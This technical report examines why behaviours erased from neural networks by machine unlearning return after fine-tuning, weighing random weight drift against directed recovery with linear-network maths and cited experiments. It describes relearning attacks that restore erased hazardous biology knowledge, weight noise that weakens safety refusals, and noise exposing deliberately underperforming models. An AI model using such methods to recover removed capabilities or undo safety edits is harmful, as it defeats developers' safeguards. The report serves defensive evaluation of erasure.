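# Whether small weight changes restore erased model behaviour: random drift or directed recovery

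## Erasing a behaviour and seeing it return

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained neural network so that it loses one behaviour or piece of knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers who work on image generators usually call it concept erasure, and this report uses "erasure" for both. Developers use it to remove private facts, copyrighted styles or weapons-related knowledge from a model without the expense of training a new one. An erased behaviour can seem to be gone when the model is released, then return when someone trains the network further, often for an unrelated purpose. This return is called recovery. Researchers' explanations for it differ over what happens to the network's internal numbers during this further training.

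### Weights as a point in space

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines weight space as the set of all possible weight values. For a network with only two weights, this space is a plane with one axis per weight, and each setting of the weights is a point on it. A language model with eight billion weights has a space with eight billion axes, where distance, direction and angle still have exact meanings.

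Training moves the point. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on the training examples, and a program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step then moves the weights a little the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. Fine-tuning is the same kind of training on a network that has already had its main training. It usually uses far less data, so the weights usually move a short distance.

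The original weights are w0, the weights just after erasure are w1, and the weights after later fine-tuning are w2. The edit, E = w1 − w0, is the change made by erasure, and the recovery update, U = w2 − w1, is the change made by later fine-tuning. Since w2 = w0 + E + U, later fine-tuning restores every original weight only if U = −E. These labels predate the current research on erasure. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, used w0, w1 and w2 in the same order for a simple model of memory and called w1 − w0 the "forgetting vector".

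Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, moves the network to a different point in weight space but leaves its outputs exactly the same. Han and colleagues list several such symmetries. A network could therefore regain an erased behaviour without returning to w0.

### How developers erase

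Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on examples of the unwanted content, called the forget set. To preserve the model's other abilities, a common variant adds a second set of examples, the retain set, and minimises −L_forget + L_retain. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call this variant gradient difference in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

A more direct method uses a task vector. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the network to be better at the unwanted task, then subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights. The result is the task vector τ, which gives a direction in weight space towards better performance on that task. Subtracting a multiple of τ from the original weights moves them in the opposite direction, so the edit is E = −λτ, where λ sets how far they move. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the method and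 used it to reduce toxic text and to remove the ability to read printed characters in images.

In distillation, one network (the student) trains to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). For erasure, the student starts from random weights rather than from w0, and the developer leaves the unwanted material out of the examples it imitates. The result is a different network with most of the old one's abilities. In the tiny networks examined in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), gradient ascent and task vectors left the weights close to where they began, whereas distillation produced a quite different internal encoding.

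A developer can also try to erase a behaviour by removing a single direction, which requires no training. Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, and some behaviours correspond roughly to one direction in the space of possible lists. The developer estimates this direction by comparing the lists produced by two groups of prompts, one that triggers the behaviour and one that does not. The developer then uses algebra to alter the weight matrices so that their outputs have no component in that direction.

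Models that behave alike after erasure can differ in how much of the erased ability remains in their weights. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle. A student model that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The formerly bilingual model's weights had therefore retained some Korean that could not be detected by testing its outputs.

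### Relearning and restoration

That experiment trained the model on Korean, so it is not very surprising that Korean returned, only that it returned so quickly. The main puzzle is why erased content can return after training on data that does not contain it.

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* One of their collections paired major events of the twentieth century with the years they happened. They erased the whole collection from a language model, retrained the model on four fifths of it, and asked about the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened is little help in dating another, so the retraining could not have taught the held-back answers, yet the model recovered them. For knowledge the model had acquired in its main training, accuracy on the held-back questions returned to at least 88% of its level before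 erasure across the erasure methods they tried.

A behaviour is relearned if the later data teach it again, and restored if it returns without being taught. By Deeb and Roger's criterion, training counts as restoration only if it would not raise the score of a model that never had the knowledge. If it would, the data are teaching some of it. Suppose a model is made to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Deeb and Roger would count the answer as removed, rather than merely hidden, only if the weights after erasure would look no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year.

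The Deeb and Roger result is limited because the retraining facts came from the same erased batch as the test facts, so the retraining directly targeted the edit. Other experiments retrain on less closely related material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes one in which researchers erased a passage of a *Harry Potter* novel and recovered it by fine-tuning on machine-written descriptions of the characters. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that an image generator that had lost the concept of an automobile produced automobiles after fine-tuning when asked for a photo of an airplane. In a test with ten erased celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough for a 12% resurgence.

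Some facts can also come back by inference, and this is neither relearning nor restoration. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied models that store a large graph of facts about people, places and things and rank new facts by plausibility. Facts in such a graph predict one another, so even a model that never saw the deleted facts will work some of them out as training continues. Fazel and colleagues therefore trained a comparison model from scratch without the deleted facts, gave both models the same further training, and counted only the difference:

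leakage = (rise in the erased model) − (rise in the comparison model)

After one recent erasure method was applied, the released model ranked the deleted facts almost as low as the comparison model did. It then received further training that contained none of those facts, and regained about as much as the erasure had removed, not counting what the comparison model also inferred. This is good evidence of restoration, because the comparison model controls for both what the training taught and what a model could guess.

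Many audits rely on how quickly the behaviour returns, which is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that a count of training steps has no natural baseline, so the auditor cannot tell whether a quick return means that the knowledge was still there or that it is easy to learn. Some erasure methods also slow fine-tuning without removing anything, and would score well on such a test.

Accidental forgetting raises a similar problem. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that when training on a new skill makes a network lose an old one, accuracy at a single moment cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or only inaccessible. Deliberate erasure differs in that someone chose the edit, and E is known exactly.

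### Three explanations

Kodama and colleagues set out two rival hypotheses in February 2026. The first, called random drift here, holds that many erasures are shallow, leaving the weights near their old values and the behaviour only just below the threshold at which it shows. Almost any small change to the weights might then restore the behaviour. Later training makes such a change, so the content of that training would hardly matter.

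Their other hypothesis, directed recovery, is that the erased behaviour relies on weights or internal directions that are also used for the material in later training. Erasure disturbs these shared features, and training on the other material moves them back towards their original values, so the erased behaviour returns. Kodama and colleagues' experiment in two-layer networks favoured this hypothesis.

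Recovery without reversal comes from Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, who found that language models could regain much of an erased habit of refusing harmful requests while over 99% of the edit stayed in the weights. On this explanation the network produces the old behaviour by some other route, around the edit. (Their case is not pure restoration, since about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples were themselves refusals.)

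The explanations can overlap. A shallow erasure is easier to undo by any means, including a directed change that reverses only part of the edit. To establish random drift, one would therefore have to show both that the edit was small and that the direction of the later change made no difference.

### Noise that damages and noise that repairs

The word "random" causes some confusion here because the older literature uses random weight changes to explain forgetting, not recovery. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a small network 100 arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs, then blurred them by teaching it five new ones. Retraining on as few as ten of the old pairings improved the other ninety almost as much, at least in the early stages. In their mathematical analysis, they represented the blurring as random noise added to every weight.

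Stone and Jupp call this damage "drift". In the networks they describe, if forgetting comes from random drift in the weights, relearning some of the lost associations improves the rest. They proved that if the weights instead shrink towards zero, relearning some associations makes the others worse, on average. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment showing that the beneficial effect can also occur in people. Participants learned a scrambled keyboard, forgot much of it, and then relearned some of the letters, after which their memory for the other letters also improved.

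None of this supports random drift as an explanation of recovery. In these models, random change does the harm and a systematic push back towards the old weights repairs it, which is much closer to directed recovery. Lee and colleagues also use noise to do damage. They mix random numbers into the weights of an erased model before distilling its outputs back into it, because the damage makes the erasure last longer. For random drift to explain recovery, noise would have to do the reverse and bring a behaviour back, which needs separate evidence.

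### Why the choice matters

Most evaluations of erasure stop at release, but users keep changing models whose weights are public. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue that developers of image generators should test for "erasure persistence" as well as the usual checks of whether the concept is gone and whether other images are still good. How best to test for and improve persistence depends on why the concept returns.

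If random drift explains the recovery, an erasure lasts when it pushes the behaviour well below the threshold. An auditor could test an erasure without any training data by adding many random changes to the weights, of about the size fine-tuning would make, and seeing whether the behaviour reappears.

If recovery is directed, that check could falsely reassure an auditor. An erased model might withstand any amount of random noise and still regain the erased behaviour after brief training on related material, so the auditor would have to fine-tune it on material that shares features with the erased content. The developer should consider where the edit is made as well as how large it is. Li and colleagues identified the attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of the input) that ordinary fine-tuning leaves most stable, and kept the erasure out of them because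 they expected later training to tend to preserve and reuse those heads. This precaution would be much less useful if the direction of later training didn't matter.

An erased behaviour can return after fine-tuning even if the edit that removed it is intact. An inspector who compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and finds the edit still in place therefore learns very little about what the model will do. Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after further training. They suspect that repeating the same edit would not remove a behaviour that had returned through a different mechanism.

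## The case for random drift

Random drift can restore an erased behaviour only if the erasure was a small edit that left the behaviour just short of appearing.

Many edits are small. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the edit (the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes) in language models with about one billion and three billion weights. Four common methods based on gradient training produced edits with lengths between 0.57 and 1.51, which in the smaller model means a typical change of about 0.00002 per weight. Methods that erase by setting selected weights to zero produced edits roughly a hundred times as long.

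There is also some evidence that erasure leaves the behaviour near the threshold. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, removed hazardous biological knowledge from a model with seven billion weights, which then answered 26% of test questions correctly. One training pass over 20 examples from the forget set raised this to 43%, and one pass over 40 examples raised it to 61%, close to the score before erasure. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the examples could have retaught the model the subject as well as disturbing its weights.

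### A margin and a threshold

A simple model shows how much a random change could do. Let the margin m(w) be a number that is positive when the behaviour appears and negative when it doesn't. For a fact, it could be the score the network gives the right answer minus the score it gives the best wrong one. After erasure the margin is −e, where e is the depth of the erasure. If g is the gradient of the margin at the erased weights, a small weight change δ gives

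m(w1 + δ) ≈ −e + g·δ

The dot product g·δ is the sum of each entry of g times the matching entry of δ. The behaviour returns when this sum is larger than e.

Now add independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation s. The sum g·δ then follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. The chance that the behaviour returns is

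P = 1 − Φ(e / (s‖g‖))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Since e is positive, P is always less than one half, however strong the noise. Noise has no preferred direction, so it pushes the behaviour further down as often as it lifts it.

In a network with 100 million weights, an erasure of depth e = 1 and a gradient g of length 10, a change that points exactly along g needs a length of only 0.1 to reach the threshold. Random noise has a 16% chance of reaching it when s‖g‖ = e, which here means s = 0.1. Noise of that size on every weight has a total length of about 0.1 × √100,000,000 = 1,000, which is 10,000 times the length of the directed change. This factor is the square root of the number of weights, because a random direction in a space with N axes typically has only about 1/√N of its length along any given line.

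Noise of that size would probably ruin the network first. *Risk-Aware Output Control* gives some idea of the tolerances involved.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports, for each of five intact image classifiers, the smallest noise that lowered accuracy by at least ten percentage points. It ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 per weight, well below the 0.1 in the example. The example's gradient length of 10 is invented, and a steeper margin would need less noise, but the disadvantage of √N would remain.

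A defender of random drift can reply that fine-tuning doesn't spread its changes evenly over every direction. Suppose its updates are random but confined to 100 directions that include g. An update of length r then typically changes the margin by r‖g‖/√100, so a length of 1 is enough for a 16% chance of restoring the behaviour. The edits Chen and colleagues measured were about that long, which makes this version of the view much more plausible. But it gives up part of the original idea, because fine-tuning must now favour the directions that control the erased behaviour, which is close to saying that the fine-tuning task and the behaviour share features. It still differs from directed recovery, because these updates would suppress the behaviour further as often as they moved it towards recovery.

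### Why noise might favour recovery

The limit of one half comes from treating the margin as a straight slope. If the surface curves, the next term of the approximation matters:

m(w1 + δ) ≈ −e + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. Averaged over the noise, the g·δ term vanishes, leaving

average m ≈ −e + ½ s² tr(H)

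The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along all the weight axes. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for noise in a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. The same algebra applies to weights.

In the earlier example, noise of 0.01 per weight leaves the threshold ten standard deviations away, so there is practically no chance of recovery if the margin changes linearly with the weights. But if tr(H) is 20,000, the same noise raises the average margin by 1, which is exactly enough to reach the threshold, and the chance of recovery rises to about one half. More curvature would raise it further. With 100 million weights, a tr(H) of 20,000 requires an average contribution of only 0.0002 per weight.

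The trace is positive if noise damages the suppression more than the behaviour underneath. Suppose the margin is the strength of the old behaviour, 4, minus the strength of the suppression, 5. Noise that weakens the behaviour by 10% and the suppression by 40% leaves 3.6 − 3 = 0.6, and the behaviour returns. If noise weakens both by the same share, the margin stays negative and the behaviour stays suppressed. Very strong noise wipes out both, so recovery should appear only over a middle range of noise strengths. It is reasonable to expect the suppression to be more fragile, since a short, late round of training produced it, while the behaviour often comes from the much longer main training.

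Fan and colleagues found signs of such fragility. They moved their erased model's weights along two random directions and plotted its loss on the forget set, which erasure had raised. The loss surface was notably sharp around the erased weights. Random directions are useful here because the curvature along one is an estimate of the average curvature. If the loss falls steeply on every side, random changes make the forgotten text easier to predict. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee correct answers, and the plots don't establish that noise the size of a fine-tuning update would restore the erased behaviour.

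The length of the noise is also a serious problem for the curvature argument. For noise of length r, the average rise in the margin is ½ r² tr(H)/N. The example above uses noise of length 100 and a trace of 20,000. Noise of length 1, which is closer to the size of a real edit, would need a trace of 200 million to raise the margin by the same average amount.

### What random drift predicts

If random drift explains the recovery, fine-tuning on recipes should restore erased chemistry knowledge about as well as fine-tuning on physics, provided the two updates are equally large. Some updates may fail, but the success rate should not depend on the subject of the training data.

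Random drift should also produce patchy recovery. Each erased fact has its own margin and gradient, so noise that gives every fact a 16% chance of returning would restore about a sixth of them, and a fresh draw would restore a different sixth. Facts with the same margin and gradient would return together, but in fewer than half of the draws. Deeb and Roger's results fit this poorly, because their models recovered most of the held-back facts. Strong curvature could remove this objection by lifting most of the margins at once.

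The most decisive test of random drift is a norm-matched random perturbation. An experimenter would fine-tune an erased model until the behaviour returned, measure the length of the weight update, and add random noise of the same length to a fresh copy of the erased model. If random drift explains the recovery, the behaviour will often return in the noisy copy too. The experimenter would need to repeat this with many draws of noise and check that the model still worked normally. Matching the length within each layer would make the test fairer, because fine-tuning may change some layers much more than others.

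### Noise in safety-trained models

In 2024, researchers found that adding noise to the weights of language models that had been made to underperform could raise their scores. This showed that random damage can sometimes uncover an ability, at least when something is suppressing it.

Safety training is a similar case, since it suppresses harmful answers that a model could otherwise give. The early evidence here went against random drift. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), random changes to the weights of a Llama 2 chat model left its safety at the same level throughout a region around the original weights, called a safety basin. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), safety collapses suddenly when the weights cross the edge of a basin.

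The case for random drift depends on a sharp edge, not on a wide, flat floor. On flat ground, the gradient and curvature are close to zero, so noise has no effect until it is large enough to reach the edge. The distance to the edge depends on direction. *AsFT* (2025) reports that a model stays safe over a long range along the line between its unaligned and aligned weights, but only over a short range along harmful directions perpendicular to that line. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) summarises earlier work in which random changes within the basin left safety intact, while fine-tuning moved the weights outside it. This contrast suggests that fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction where the edge is close, although the evidence would be stronger if the random changes and the fine-tuning updates had been equally long.

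More recent tests did show an effect. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to all the weights of two safety-trained chat models and gave them harmful requests. They scored the answers with three automatic checks. Two of these, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, are language models that judge an answer's content. The third, the prefix check, looks only for a standard refusal at the start. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a rise means general damage.

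| Model | Noise level | Perplexity | Unsafe, HarmBench | Unsafe, Llama Guard | Unsafe, prefix check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| | 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| | 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| | 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | none | 7.6 | 29.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| | 1 | 10.0 | 31.4% | 32.7% | 33.1% |
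| | 1.5 | 13.9 | 30.2% | 33.8% | 35.9% |
| | 2 | 22.1 | 24.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |

In the Llama model, all three scores rise as the noise increases, as expected from the curvature argument if refusal is more fragile than the ability to answer. The Qwen results are less clear because, at the highest noise level, the HarmBench score falls below its starting value while the other two scores rise.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the checks. When Liu and colleagues rounded the Qwen model's weights and activations so coarsely that its perplexity passed 3,000, the prefix check marked every answer unsafe and the HarmBench classifier marked none. A model producing gibberish doesn't refuse, but it doesn't help anyone cause harm either. The rises at high noise, where perplexity has more than doubled, may therefore reflect a good deal of general damage to the model. Better evidence comes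 from the Llama model at noise level 1, where the HarmBench score rises by four points and perplexity by about a quarter. This effect is real but modest, and most of the refusals remain.

Liu and colleagues did not match the noise to the length of any fine-tuning update, so their experiment cannot show whether ordinary fine-tuning works in the same way. Real edits are small, which gives some reason to doubt that it does. A change of length 1, spread at random over a billion weights, changes each weight by about 0.00003. The most sensitive of the five image classifiers lost ten points of accuracy only at about thirty times that much noise, though language models may differ.

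### Erasing with noise in mind

Another way to test the fragility of an erasure is to make it resistant to noise and see whether it also becomes resistant to training. Fan and colleagues did this with random smoothing, which adds random changes to the weights during erasure and minimises the average forget loss over them:

L_smooth(w) = average of L_forget(w + δ) over random δ

One experiment compared random smoothing with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for the small weight change that would most undo the erasure and trains the model to withstand it. All the erased models initially answered about 26% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. After one pass over 20 forget-set examples, the score rose to 43% with ordinary erasure, 35% with random smoothing and 30% with sharpness-aware minimisation. After three passes, the scores were 63%, 58% and 41%.

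Resistance to random noise gave some protection, as random drift would suggest, but most of that protection was gone after three passes. Protection against the worst direction lasted much better. If relearning acted on the weights like random noise, preparing for random noise should have been enough. The comparison is imperfect because the two defences may not have been equally strong, and because the retraining examples came from the forget set and could teach the material directly.

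Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, obtained a larger benefit from a related method. A zeroth-order optimiser doesn't compute the gradient of the loss directly. It nudges the weights both ways along random directions, compares the losses, and steps accordingly:

estimated gradient = average of [L(w + μu) − L(w − μu)] / (2μ) × u

Here u is a random direction and μ is the size of the nudge. On average, this follows the gradient of a noise-averaged loss much like the one in random smoothing. Lang and colleagues used it to erase the *Harry Potter* books from a language model. After 100 steps of relearning, the model retained less of the books than models erased with the other optimisers they compared, including random smoothing. However, the initial erasure was weaker, and the model lost more of its other knowledge.

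Tolerance of noise may not fully explain why zeroth-order erasure lasts. Lang and colleagues also tested models whose weights lay on the straight line between those produced by the zeroth-order method and those produced by an ordinary optimiser. Performance varied along the line, which they took as a sign that the two methods had reached separate regions of weight space. The erasure might last because of the region the zeroth-order method reached, and its resistance to small random changes might be only one consequence of that.

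### Noise in activations

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, ran a control in which the random change does match the effective one in size. They taught language models facts about 200 invented authors, then trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about 1% of the authors. While an erased model was answering, they shifted its activations in a few consecutive layers, either in a direction calculated to reverse the suppression or by the same distance in random Gaussian directions.

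In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the calculated direction recovered over half of the lost performance in English. The random directions also produced some recovery, but it was much smaller and less consistent across languages and layers. These disturbances were large, and for English the added vector was half as long as the activation it altered. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a large enough random change partly dilutes the suppression. This is the same mechanism as in the curvature argument, where noise helps by weakening the suppression rather than by happening to point in the right direction.

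The control is the closest of these experiments to a norm-matched test on an erased model, and its result suggests that the direction of a change matters more than its size. It is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, because it changed the activations during each answer, not the weights. A weight change affects activations differently for each input, so a small random change to the weights may not have the same effect as a large random change to the activations in a few layers.

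## The case for directed recovery

If the direction of a later weight change matters more than its size, something must steer fine-tuning toward recovery. On the directed-recovery view, this happens because an edit also damages other memories stored in the same weights, and training that repairs those memories restores part of the erased one.

### The pull in a linear network

A linear network with one output computes y = w·x, the sum of each input number times its weight. Suppose the original weights w0 give the right answer on every fine-tuning example. Erasure changes the weights to w1 = w0 + E. Fine-tuning then reduces the squared error on the fine-tuning examples to zero.

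For each example, the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of the input x, so every training step moves the weights by a combination of the fine-tuning inputs. The total update U is therefore also a combination of these inputs, which means it lies in their span. At the end of training, w2 gives the same answers as w0 on all these examples, so the remaining difference, w2 − w0 = E + U, is at right angles to every fine-tuning input.

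Let P be the projection onto the span, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the span and discards the rest. Then P(E + U) = 0. Since U already lies in the span, PU = U, and so

U = −PE

Fine-tuning cancels the part of the edit that lies in the span of its inputs and leaves the rest in place. The cosine of the angle between U and −E, the update that would undo the edit completely, is

cos(U, −E) = ‖PE‖ / ‖E‖

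This is 1 if the whole edit lies in the span and close to 0 if hardly any of it does. If PE = 0, the edit changed none of the answers on the fine-tuning examples, so training has no error to correct and restores nothing. In a linear network, training on familiar material can therefore restore an erased memory only if the erasure also damaged the network's answers on that material.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose the erased item has input (1, 0) and the edit is E = (−1, 0), which lowers the network's answer on that item by 1 and gives a squared error of 1. The developer then fine-tunes on a single item with input (0.6, 0.8). The edit lowered the answer on this item by 0.6, so training adds 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) to the weights. The cosine between this change and −E is 0.6. The change also raises the answer on the erased item by 0.36, which leaves it 0.64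 too low and reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.41. If the fine-tuning input were (0, 1), the edit would not have affected the answer on that item, so training would leave the weights unchanged and the squared error would stay at 1.

The right answers to the two items can be completely unrelated. All that matters is that both inputs use the first weight.

Other edits would have produced the same error on the erased item. The table compares three of them, each followed by fine-tuning on (0.6, 0.8).

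| Edit E | Squared error on erased item after erasure | Squared error on fine-tuning item after erasure | ‖PE‖ / ‖E‖ | Squared error on erased item after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.75) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| (−1, −1.33) | 1 | 2.78 | 1 | 0 |

A developer who tested only the erased item could not tell these edits apart. The edit (−1, −1.33) lies entirely along the fine-tuning input, so fine-tuning removes all of it. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* proves that larger linear networks also have starting points from which learning one set of associations brings the error on another set to zero, provided there are at least as many weights as associations.

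A careful developer would aim for the edit (−1, 0.75) because it leaves the answer to the other item unchanged. In a linear network, training on retained examples cannot undo an erasure that leaves the answers to those examples exactly as they were, but other training data might. After this edit, fine-tuning on a familiar item with the input (0.8, 0.6) would still reduce the squared error on the erased item from 1 to 0.52.

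### Several rounds of training

Users may fine-tune a model many times on different material. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses a linear model trained on one task after another. If a single setting of the weights fits all the tasks, each round of training is a projection, so the distance from the weights to that setting never grows. So if w0 fits every later task, further training can bring the weights closer to w0 but never take them further away.

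In the two-weight example, fine-tuning on (0.6, 0.8) after the edit (−1, 0) leaves the weights at a displacement of (−0.64, 0.48) from w0. The answer to the item (0, 1), which the edit had not affected, is now wrong by 0.48. Training on that item moves the displacement to (−0.64, 0), and a second round on (0.6, 0.8) lowers the squared error on the erased item from 0.41 to 0.17. Another round on each item lowers it to 0.07. Training on (0, 1) alone restored nothing, but it helps when alternated with training on (0.6, 0.8). Training on both items at once would restore w0, because their inputs span the plane.

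Evron and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a shared solution when a model has far more weights than it needs to fit its data. They also note that results for linear regression carry over to deep networks that behave almost linearly as their weights change. The derivation then uses the gradient of the network's output in place of the input x. In this sense, two examples share features if their gradients are not at right angles. This defines the "partially shared" features in Kodama and colleagues' hypothesis exactly, at least for small changes to the weights.

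### Hinton and Plaut's explanation

The idea is much older than machine unlearning. Hinton and Sejnowski first described the relearning effect in *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines* (1986), and Hinton and Plaut analysed it a year later. They reasoned that the knowledge behind each association is spread over many connections, so retraining on a few associations leaves all the weights "pushed back towards the values that they used to have".

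They measure this transfer by dividing the improvement in an association B after a small step of retraining on another association A by the improvement that an equally long step of retraining on B would have caused. This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For a network without hidden layers and random inputs of zeros and ones, they calculated an average ratio of 0.25 after random noise had damaged the weights.

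A quarter is modest for one pair, but the contributions add up. Suppose 50 of 100 associations are in the retraining set. An association outside it receives 0.25 from each of the 50. An association inside it receives 1 from its own retraining and 0.25 from each of the other 49. The ratio of the two improvements is

(50 × 0.25) / (1 + 49 × 0.25) = 0.94

At the start of retraining, the associations left out of it improve almost as fast as those being retrained, which agrees well with Hinton and Plaut's network simulations.

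The result depends on the angle between the inputs. If two inputs are exactly at right angles, retraining on one does nothing for the other. Random inputs whose entries average zero are almost at right angles in a large network, and the transfer between any one pair shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs. But larger networks can hold more associations, so retraining a fixed fraction of a full network still produces the same relative improvement in the rest.

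Hinton and Plaut also found that the transfer weakens as retraining goes on. In a two-weight network, the weight settings that satisfy one association form a straight line. As retraining moves the weights towards one association's line, they can cross the other's line and continue past it, so the second association improves and then gets worse. They mention another limit, which may matter more for heavily trained models. With enough learning, networks tend to use different units for unrelated items. If the erased material and the fine-tuning material no longer share units, training on one is unlikely to restore the other.

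The two-line picture is only a guide for networks with hidden layers, so none of this shows that their weights moved back. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (Atkins and Murre, 1998) tested this by tracking the weights of three-layer networks with a measure of vector similarity. Across different learning conditions, recovery was greater when the weights moved further back towards their original values. The paper also separated recovery from generalisation, in which retraining on some items would help with the others even if the network had never learned them. Networks with hidden units showed recovery without generalisation. This is strong early evidence for directed recovery, although it comes from retraining on part of the original material.

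### Recovery from unrelated tasks

Harvey and Stone (1995) asked in *Unicycling Helps Your French* whether entirely new material could have the same effect. The title refers to a joke about a student who has forgotten some French and revises for an exam by learning to unicycle. They wrote that this could work only if French and unicycling used some of the same connections between neurons. The two tasks would not have to be similar in any other way.

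One argument for directed recovery is geometric. Let A be the point in weight space where the network performs an old task perfectly. Forgetting moves the weights a distance r in a random direction, to a point B on a sphere around A. Training on a new task then moves them in a straight line towards a point C that is a distance d from A. If the line from B to C passes through the inside of the sphere, the weights at first come closer to A, and performance on the old task improves.

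The line enters the sphere unless C is outside it and B lies on the cap that faces C. The edge of this cap is at an angle θ from the direction of C, where cos θ = r/d. If d is about 1.4 times r, the cap covers a quarter of a circle in two dimensions, about 15% of a sphere in three, and less than 1% in ten. In a network with thousands of weights, the initial movement is almost certain to be towards A.

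The likely improvement can be tiny, however. In a space with many dimensions, the displacement from A to B is almost at right angles to the direction from A to C. After the weights have gone a fraction t of the way from B to C, their distance from A is therefore about

√((1 − t)²r² + t²d²)

If d equals r, the distance from A falls to a minimum of 0.71r halfway along. If d is ten times r, the distance falls only to 0.995r, about 1% of the way along, and then rises to 10r by the end. The argument implies that a brief improvement is very likely in large networks, but it is not a reason to expect a large or lasting one.

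Harvey and Stone tested the prediction on a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. They trained it on 100 random pairs of binary patterns and then made it forget them. In one experiment, they did this by training it on five new pairs, which moved the weights a distance of about 7 on average. In the other, they added a random vector of length 7 to the weights. They then trained the network on another five new pairs and measured its performance on the original 100. Each experiment had 380 runs.

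When new training had caused the forgetting, performance on the original pairs improved in 241 runs (63%) after one pass through the new data. After the fifth pass, the share of improved runs was below half. When random noise had caused the forgetting, 248 runs (65%) improved after one pass, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes.

These results support a real but weak effect. Harvey and Stone counted how many runs improved, not by how much, and all the runs used the same original task. They also reported another possible explanation that Geoffrey Hinton had suggested to them: training on new pairs might make the outputs less extreme in general, which can reduce squared error without restoring any particular memory.

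The effect was weaker than the geometry predicted, and Harvey and Stone named several assumptions whose failure could explain the gap. Training rarely follows a straight line, and forgetting caused by other training does not move the weights in a random direction. The displacement may also be confined to fewer dimensions than the full weight space. Many settings of the weights can perform the new task equally well, and training may move the weights toward the nearest one instead of a fixed point C. This last problem is clearest in the linear network, where training does not change any part of the edit outside the span of the new inputs.

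### Free-lunch learning

Stone later studied a lasting version of the effect with the statistician Peter Jupp. In *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007), they considered a linear network with n weights that learns two sets of associations, A1 and A2, of sizes n1 and n2. Isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction, then makes the network partly forget both sets. The network relearns only A2. Free-lunch learning has occurred if its error on A1 also falls.

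They proved that this happens more often than not by pairing each noisy starting point with its mirror image. In the two-weight example, the displacement (−1, 0) has a mirror image of equal length, (−0.28, 0.96). Fine-tuning on (0.6, 0.8) moves both to (−0.64, 0.48). From (−1, 0), the squared error on the other item falls from 1 to 0.41. From (−0.28, 0.96), it rises from 0.08 to 0.41. The improvement of 0.59 is larger than the loss of 0.33, and isotropic noise is equally likely to produce either displacement. In every such pair, if fine-tuning raises the error from one starting point, it lowers the error from the other by at least as much.

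The average improvement has a simple formula. If the noise vector has length 1, the input numbers have variance 1 and the network has at least as many weights as associations, the expected fall in squared error for each association in A1 is

n2 / n

The average error before relearning is 1 on this scale, so n2/n is also the expected share of the damage that relearning repairs. This is because relearning A2 removes the noise's projection onto the span of n2 inputs, and a random vector in n dimensions has on average n2/n of its squared length in such a span.

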